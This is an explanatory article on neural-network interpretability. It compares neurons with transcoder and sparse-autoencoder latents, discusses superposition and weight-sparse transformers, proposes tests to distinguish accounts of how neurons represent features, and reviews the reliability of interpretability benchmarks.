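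They examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For six of them, the table gives the share of active latents that were neuron features at a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | First half of layers | Second half of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
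| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

In the second half of the model, the share was above 50 per cent for seven of the 13 transcoders. Neuron features make up a much smaller part of the dictionary, about 7 per cent in the later layers of Gemma 3 4B, but they are active far more often than other latents.

An earlier study traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching latents in a transcoder, and ablating these latents' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

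In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the median neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron (a ratio of 0.34). The latent seems to cover only part of what activates the neuron. Most matched neurons have two or three such latents, usually including one for each sign, and a latent can also stay inactive when the neuron is only weakly active.

In one case study, Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red" using three polysemantic neurons rather than a neuron dedicated to red. Transcoder latents at the same point each combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. When one of these latents is active, the activations of a neuron it combines form a cluster separate from that neuron's unrelated activations. The transcoder seems to have separated one context-dependent role of the neuron from its other roles.

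### Are the other latents real?

If neuron features are the part of a transcoder that reflects the network, they should recur in a transcoder trained with a different seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the recurring latents, using Paulo and Belrose's similarity threshold of 0.7.

| Latents per transcoder | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
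|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred in transcoders of every size. Among the other latents, the proportion that recurred fell from about 9 per cent in the smallest transcoder to 1 per cent in the largest. The dictionary with a million latents had only 22,000 recurring ones, close to 20,480, which is twice the number of neurons in the layer.

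They also compared how the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to small changes in their inputs. The full transcoder's response had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The neuron features alone did equally well, while the other latents reached only about 0.05. Those latents help reproduce the layer's output but seem to reveal little about how the layer computes it. The test covers only small changes, and larger ones might give a different result.

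Shabalin and Piotrowski claim in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, but their results don't fully support this. They also trained JumpReLU transcoders, in which each latent has a learned threshold. One transcoder with 262,000 latents had about 67,000 recurring latents and only 13,000 neuron features. At least 54,000 latents therefore recurred without matching a neuron, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these latents represent.

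Training may also account for some of the instability in the TopK transcoders. Their other latents stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median similarity of 0.48. Two runs with different starting directions would then learn different latents, even if better training could produce the same features in both.

Another of the paper's comparisons gives neurons an unfair advantage. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in the MLP layers, the model's predictions were poor. After they trained a linear correction to each layer's output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders. But they trained this correction partly to match the original model's predictions, and they didn't adjust the public transcoders in the same way.

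### Where neurons fall short

The clearest result against neurons concerns two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 such phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the single unit that best detected it. They then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 per cent of the phrases when the units were transcoder latents, and for 0.0 per cent when they were neurons.

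The neurons had nevertheless done very well as probes, ranking a text with the phrase above one without it 98.8 per cent of the time on average. A neuron can therefore help detect a phrase in a carefully chosen set of examples even if it responds much more strongly to other things. This fits the earlier finding that several polysemantic neurons can together identify a phrase that none of them represents alone.

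The size of the difference depends on the transcoder. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7 per cent for latents from a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6 per cent for those from an ordinary TopK transcoder, and 0.6 per cent for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are also unsure how far the model itself represents features like these phrases, since a transcoder may learn latents for them just to improve its reconstruction.

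Early layers are a broader problem. When the researchers traced how models reached particular predictions, neuron features made up at most a third of the latents in the early layers, and an even smaller share of the most influential ones. In the late layers, the share was at least 40 per cent for all but one transcoder, and it hardly changed when only the most influential latents were counted. The researchers suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful for a transcoder to copy.

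Even in later layers, neurons are easiest to understand at their strongest activations. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to decide which unit a further excerpt belonged to. The model did about as well on neurons as on latents when all the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse on neurons when they came from the whole range of activations.

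### Training networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a network whose neurons have less opportunity to mix features. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights during the first half of training, until about one in 1,000 of all weights was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

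They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the loss below a fixed target, then counted the remaining connections. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. They fixed each removed unit at its average over the whole training distribution, so it couldn't supply information that was common to the task's examples.

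One circuit of 12 units and nine connections closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

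Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a list incorrectly, and that the signal would become too weak in a very long list. Both predictions were correct for the complete model, which is better evidence than the circuit's small size that they understood how it works.

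Weight-sparse models are easier to interpret, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making the weights sparser while keeping the total number of parameters fixed also worsens predictions. Larger models improve the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the most capable ones.

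Even these networks contain polysemantic neurons, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful, or that the models may be too narrow. Their results don't show that ordinary networks are organised in the same way. If anything, the difference in circuit size and the 100,000 connections in the agreement circuit suggest that ordinary training leaves the connections between neurons much more tangled.

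Neurons are still a sensible first choice for tracing how a recent model reaches a particular answer, with each neuron's positive and negative activations counted separately. They need no extra training and, unlike transcoders, leave no reconstruction error. But finding a neuron in a circuit shows only what it does on that task. For example, researchers would have to check what else activates the Texas neurons, even moderately, before using them to monitor whether a model is representing Texas.

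## What tests would tell the accounts apart?

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons or about 200 SAE latents can account for subject-verb agreement. When two kinds of unit do equally well, we need a test for which the accounts behind them predict different results. Many of the usual tests don't distinguish the accounts. A probe for cats, for instance, should succeed whether a network represents cats with one neuron, with a direction across many neurons, or with one of a neuron's several roles.

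### How strong a claim does each account need?

Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels.

| Level | Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The activations carry some information about the feature | Some decoder does better than a guess made without the activations |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder can recover the feature's value | The decoder's R² is within a chosen tolerance of 1 |
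| 3. Identification | The feature has a particular direction | A method recovers that direction from the activations, up to sign and scale |
| 4. Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves the same after the swap |
| 5. Causal deployment | The network uses the feature in a particular way | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
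| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation describes how the network computes | It correctly predicts the effects of changes it wasn't fitted to |

Evidence for one level doesn't automatically support the others. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment by Bal (2026) in which each of 22 features had a matching direction in an SAE's dictionary, with a cosine similarity above 0.90. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 matching latents never activated when their feature was present, so ablating them could not have any effect. In a degraded dictionary, up to 17 failed to activate. The directions of these inactive latents would pass a test at level 3 even though the latents themselves would fail one at level 5.

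The four accounts need different levels. Superposition needs level 2 for many features at once, and level 3 because overlap is a property of the directions themselves. The account based on orthogonal directions needs the same two levels, but with the finding that the directions do not overlap. The architecture already supplies the directions for the whole-neuron account, but that account needs level 5 in every context where the neuron is active. The account based on context-dependent roles also needs level 5, with interventions on a neuron's inputs as well as its output.

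Level 6 is the hardest to reach. The closest example so far is probably a weight-sparse transformer that counts brackets. Researchers used its bracket-counting circuit to predict two mistakes, and the full model made both.

We can't use Level 4 to tell the accounts apart unless we also limit the number of units. The full set of neurons reproduces a layer exactly, and so does any rotation of them that we undo afterwards.

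### Seven tests and their predictions

The table gives each account's prediction for a layer with m neurons. "Proposed" means nobody seems to have run the test as described here on a trained language model.

| Test | Whole neurons | Orthogonal directions | Overlapping directions | Context-dependent roles | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare neurons, rotations and dictionaries at equal sparsity | Neurons match dictionaries | A learned rotation matches dictionaries | Dictionaries with more than m units win | Neurons do well in one context, worse across several | Partly run |
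| Count features that are both recoverable and used | At most m | At most m | Can exceed m | Can exceed m | Proposed |
| Cut one subset of a neuron's inputs | Weakens the neuron's one feature | Damages one feature, spares others | Damages one feature, spares others | Damages one role, spares others | Related versions run |
| Activate two features together | Both readable | Both readable | Errors follow overlaps with what later layers read | Errors where roles share a neuron | Run in toy models |
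| Vary width and feature sparsity in training | Little change | Little change | Less sharing in wider layers, more with sparser features | Fewer roles per neuron in wider layers | Run in toy models |
| Repeat with new seeds | Same features, each on one neuron | Same features, new mixtures | Same features, possibly new overlaps | Same roles, possibly new partners | Run mostly for dictionaries |
| Predict held-out interventions at equal description length | Neurons win | Rotated units win | Dictionary units win | Split neurons win | Proposed |

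Overlapping directions and context-dependent roles make nearly the same prediction in several rows. The co-activation test is the most promising way to separate them.

### Units compared at equal sparsity

The two-neuron layer from earlier shows what to expect from the first test. Its three input pairs, ab, cd and ef, produce the activations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the pairs are equally common and occur one at a time, an average of 1.33 neurons are active. After a random rotation, 2 coordinates are active, because almost every rotation makes both coordinates non-zero for all three pairs. With a dictionary of the three directions, only 1 latent needs to be active.

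So neurons do better than random rotations here even though the directions overlap. That result would show that the neuron axes matter, but not that each neuron represents one feature.

Existing comparisons of latents and neurons in language models give conflicting results. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Marks and colleagues (2025) of subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, in which about 100 latents explained most of the behaviour and about 1,500 neurons explained only half. In Llama 3.1 8B, neurons did as well as latents after Arora and colleagues improved how they measured and ranked them. The models differ too, but the outcome clearly depends on how researchers choose the units.

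Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the replacement scores of neurons and transcoders. This score measures how much of the influence on a prediction passes through the chosen units without going through an error term. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the public Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The result of this test therefore depends on the type of dictionary used.

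Testing the account based on orthogonal directions requires another method for comparison, a learned rotation with only m units. Cunningham and colleagues came close to this test by including independent component analysis, but they compared interpretability scores, not circuits.

### Counting features against width

If a layer represents more than m independent features and uses them all, the first two accounts can't be complete. For gated neurons, a defender of whole neurons could count each sign as a separate feature and raise the limit to 2m. The test is hard to apply because we first have to decide what counts as an independent feature.

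If we fit a linear readout of each of many uncorrelated properties from a layer's m neurons, the R² values can add up to at most m, however the layer works. This is because each R² is the squared length of the standardized property's projection onto the space spanned by the m activations, and for uncorrelated properties these squared lengths add up to at most the number of dimensions. A layer with 1,000 neurons can therefore have at most 1,052 uncorrelated properties with a linear R² of 0.95 or more.

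So a count based on linear R² will never show much superposition among independent features, even where there is a lot of it. The readout has to be nonlinear, though a simple threshold can be enough. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. They trained logistic-regression probes to detect whether each of the 4,096 most common features was active. The probes' average F1 score was 0.974, with more than five probed features per dimension.

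If we don't require features to be independent, the count becomes meaningless for a different reason. If a layer represents f₁ and f₂ along orthogonal directions, a probe can also read f₁ + f₂, f₁ − f₂ and any number of other combinations, and editing along those directions may well change the output too. We could then count a thousand features in a plane where the layer represents only two.

Each feature on the list also needs an intervention to show that the network uses it. For a layer with thousands of neurons, this means thousands of experiments, and somebody first has to think of each property to test.

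### Cutting part of a neuron's input

We can test whether a neuron has separate roles by removing one group of its inputs and leaving the rest of the neuron intact.

Neuron 1 of the two-neuron layer reads a, b, c and d. The table gives the activations for each pair after a change to neuron 1 and what the next layer then detects.

| Change to neuron 1 | ab on | cd on | ef on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1), ab | (1, 0), cd | (0, 1), ef |
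| Cut a and b | (0, 1), ef | (1, 0), cd | (0, 1), ef |
| Cut c and d | (1, 1), ab | (0, 0), nothing | (0, 1), ef |
| Cut a and c | (0, 1), ef | (0, 0), nothing | (0, 1), ef |
| Set to zero | (0, 1), ef | (0, 0), nothing | (0, 1), ef |

Cutting a and b makes the next layer misclassify ab as ef but leaves cd intact. Cutting c and d does the reverse, and zeroing the neuron damages both. The fourth row is a control in which cutting a and c removes as many connections as cutting a and b, but does as much damage as zeroing the whole neuron, because neither remaining input can overcome the bias alone. We should therefore compare any proposed split with random splits of the same size.

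This result is evidence against the account in which a neuron has a single indivisible feature, but it is consistent with the other three accounts. The account based on overlapping directions also predicts which mistake occurs, because the direction for ab is (1, 1), and losing its first entry leaves (0, 1), the direction for ef.

A defender of whole neurons could also reply that one feature can have two sources. A neuron for dog heads might detect left-facing and right-facing heads through different inputs, so cutting one group of inputs would leave its response to the other heads intact. To answer this, we have to look at what later layers do with the neuron's output.

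In the two-neuron layer, if we replace the contribution that a and b make to neuron 1 with the one that c and d would make, the next layer still detects ab. The neuron's roles are therefore separate only on its incoming side.

Researchers have run several related experiments. Dreyer and colleagues sorted images by the inputs that drove a neuron, which gives candidate groups of connections to cut, but they didn't cut them. Gupta and Kumar altered the image itself, which changes the input to every neuron. Sawmya and colleagues pruned a neuron differently for different clusters of inputs, and Kong and colleagues split neurons and continued training. Removing a rank-one part in parameter decomposition is probably the closest match, since it cuts a pattern of inputs from several neurons at once.

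Choosing which inputs to cut is harder in a language model because, when features overlap, the apparent strength of a connection between two features in different layers includes interference from other features. In a report discussed by Shi and colleagues, Olah and colleagues (2025) found that for one feature in a one-layer language model, the real connections and the interference were similar in size, so no cut-off could separate them. They describe the report as low-confidence, but if the problem is common, choosing input groups by connection strength alone will often give the wrong groups.

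### Two features at once

If features share space, turning them on together should cause errors, and their directions should predict which ones. The table gives these predictions for the two-neuron layer. Each pair has a reading of 1 when it is on alone.

| Pairs on | Sum of their directions | Actual activations | Reading for ab | Reading for cd | Reading for ef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab and cd | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
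| ab and ef | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| cd and ef | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pairs ab and cd share neuron 1, and their directions overlap. When both are on, their readings are too high, but the next layer still detects the right two pairs. The pairs cd and ef share no neuron, and their directions are orthogonal, but when both are on, the next layer misses both and detects ab, which isn't there.

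This result separates roles from directions. If we considered each neuron's roles in isolation, we would wrongly predict interference between ab and cd and none between cd and ef. The dot products between the stored directions lead to the same wrong prediction. The correct prediction comes from how the next layer reads the activations. It detects ab by adding the two neurons' activations and applying a bias of −1. The pairs cd and ef each add 1 to that sum, and the bias cancels only one of these contributions. The layer detects cd by subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1, and ef by the reverse subtraction, so cd and ef cancel each other.

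To run the test on a trained network, a researcher would start with features whose stored directions are known, use the next layer's weights to estimate how strongly each feature affects the readings of the others, and predict which combinations will cause errors. The researcher would then produce those combinations and measure the errors. This works in toy models, as with the three directions at 120 degrees that cancel when all are on. Nobody seems to have done it systematically in a language model.

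The experiment would need a control for rarity. Superposition is most useful for features that seldom occur together, so the most informative combinations are also rare in the training data, and the network might handle them badly for that reason alone. The experiment should therefore test whether the network fails more often on combinations predicted to interfere than on equally rare combinations with little predicted interference.

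### Wider layers and new seeds

Changing a layer's width can distinguish a shortage of neurons from incidental polysemanticity, which would persist even in a layer with neurons to spare. Shabalin and Piotrowski's test on two-word phrases offers suggestive evidence. Neurons in Gemma 3 4B almost always failed the test, while neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B passed it for 20.1 per cent of phrases. The second model is a mixture of experts, which has many more MLP neurons but uses only some of them on each token. We would expect its higher pass rate if a shortage of neurons forces phrases to share them, but the models also differ in other ways. A proper test would train models that differ only in width. Researchers could also add invented phrases to the training text at chosen frequencies to vary the sparsity of particular features.

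Seed experiments have mostly involved retraining SAEs or transcoders on the same network, so they test the dictionary more than the network. Retraining the network would show whether the same features share neurons each time. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a given pair of features would share a neuron in about one in 2,000 runs if sharing were incidental. If the features for cats and cars shared a neuron much more often, something in the data or the architecture would have to explain it. This test would help explain why features share neurons more than it would help decide which of the four accounts is right, since all four allow the same features to recur.

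### Predicting new interventions

In the most general test, each team explains a model's behaviour within the same limit on description length, one using neurons, another using latents, and so on. A third party then intervenes on the model in ways that none of the teams has seen, and the explanation that best predicts the results wins. This would be evidence at level 6.

The result could depend heavily on how we measure length. Naming 200 of the 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B takes fewer than 4,000 bits, because anyone who has the model already has the neurons. Describing a transcoder latent also requires its reading and writing directions, each with 4,096 numbers. At eight bits per number, 200 latents take about 13 million bits. Counting all of those bits against one task seems unfair when the dictionary serves thousands, so they should probably be divided among the tasks, but then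 which description is shorter may depend on how many tasks we include.

The choice of interventions could also bias the test. Ablating single neurons would favour explanations made of neurons, and steering along SAE directions would favour explanations made of latents. Changing the input text is more neutral, but it can't test network states that no text produces.

### Do the measuring tools work?

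Several of these tests rely on SAEs and on scores for judging them. We can check both on data with planted features, where we know the right answer.

In SynthSAEBench, the most common features are active on up to 40 per cent of inputs and the rarest on about one in 2,000. On average, 34 features are active at once. Many belong to trees, in which a more specific feature can be active only when its parent is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they assume that SAEs for language models are also too small. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88 at detecting the features its latents matched, compared with 0.974 for the supervised probes. Since the features in this benchmark are directions, the SAEs themselves are the cause of the shortfall.

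Reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well SAEs recovered the features. SAEs that choose their latents one at a time, by a method called matching pursuit, explained the most variance but recovered the features badly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between features by reducing the number of dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better but recovered the features even worse, apparently because they exploited the interference.

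Even measures of recovery can produce conflicting rankings. Korznikov and colleagues ran four SAE designs on the same benchmark and scored the similarity between true and learned directions. With 100 active latents, TopK scored 0.825 and Matryoshka 0.375, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked Matryoshka first among the designs they tested, which did not include plain TopK. The two studies used different training settings and different rules for matching latents to features, so a claim that one design recovers features best should specify the settings and the matching rule.

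Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used the planted features to check scores from SAEBench. He trained 35 SAEs and added an oracle that had 4,096 of the true directions and their exact values. Three of the scores could run on artificial data:

- Sparse probing measures how well a few latents detect a property.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the latents that matter most to a classifier for one class, and compares the damage with that to classifiers for related classes.
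- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for the unwanted property are ablated.

The table gives the correlation between each score and the true recovery of directions, at the standard settings.

| Score | Correlation with true recovery | Main problem |
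|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the task | Nearly every SAE scores above 0.99 on single features |
| TPP | −0.03 | Unrelated to recovery |
| SCR | 0.65 | Ranks the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs |

When SCR ablated 500 latents instead of 10, its correlation with recovery fell to −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. We can't use a score that ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones to test whether directions are better units than neurons.

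Some scores are also very noisy. Chanin evaluated one SAE for Gemma-2-2B five times with different seeds. Its TPP score with 50 latents averaged 0.094, and a difference between two single runs would have to reach 0.083 to be reliable. He then trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times each. The four versions differed by more than chance variation on only 7 of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction.

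### Known features in a trained network

Board games are a compromise between artificial activations and language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied transformers trained only on lists of moves from chess or Othello. The chess model's next move is legal 99.8 per cent of the time, so it must keep track of the board. The properties to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3", are easy to list.

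Over 500 SAEs were trained for each game and scored in two ways. Coverage takes the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property and averages these scores across properties. Board reconstruction predicts a property whenever any latent that is at least 95 per cent precise for it is active, then scores the resulting board. Shi and colleagues report the results for chess.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
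|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The random model does far worse here than in the tests on language, where random controls often came close to trained SAEs. The gap between the two scores may mean that the chess latents are narrower than the properties on the list. If five latents each detect a different fifth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never make a false detection, each has an F1 of only 0.33, but together they detect every case. Such narrow latents could be the result of feature splitting, or the model may really represent configurations of pieces.

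Different measures gave conflicting results on these models too. Gated SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than another SAE design, but the other design matched or exceeded them on coverage of the board. SAEs with 8,192 latents recovered more of the board than those with 4,096, although the usual measures didn't distinguish the two sizes.

A high score can also come from the move list. In layer 1, where probes found little information about the board, SAEs still scored 0.52 on board reconstruction. When Karvonen and colleagues excluded pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01.

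The chess model comes close to passing the counting test. Its activations have 512 dimensions, and the list contains 768 combinations of piece and square, of which 736 are possible because pawns can't stand on the first or last rank. If each of these has its own direction, some directions must overlap. However, the properties aren't independent, because no square holds two pieces and many pieces usually stay on a few squares. The probes also show only that the information is accessible (level 2), not that the model uses all 736 properties separately.

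Neither benchmark compares the four accounts. SynthSAEBench assumes overlapping directions, and the board-game study looks for directions in the residual stream, where the axes have no special status. A better check would be to build a network for each account, run all seven tests on each network and see whether they identify the right account. Overlapping directions and context-dependent roles might be hard to build into separate networks, since the two-neuron layer already has both.
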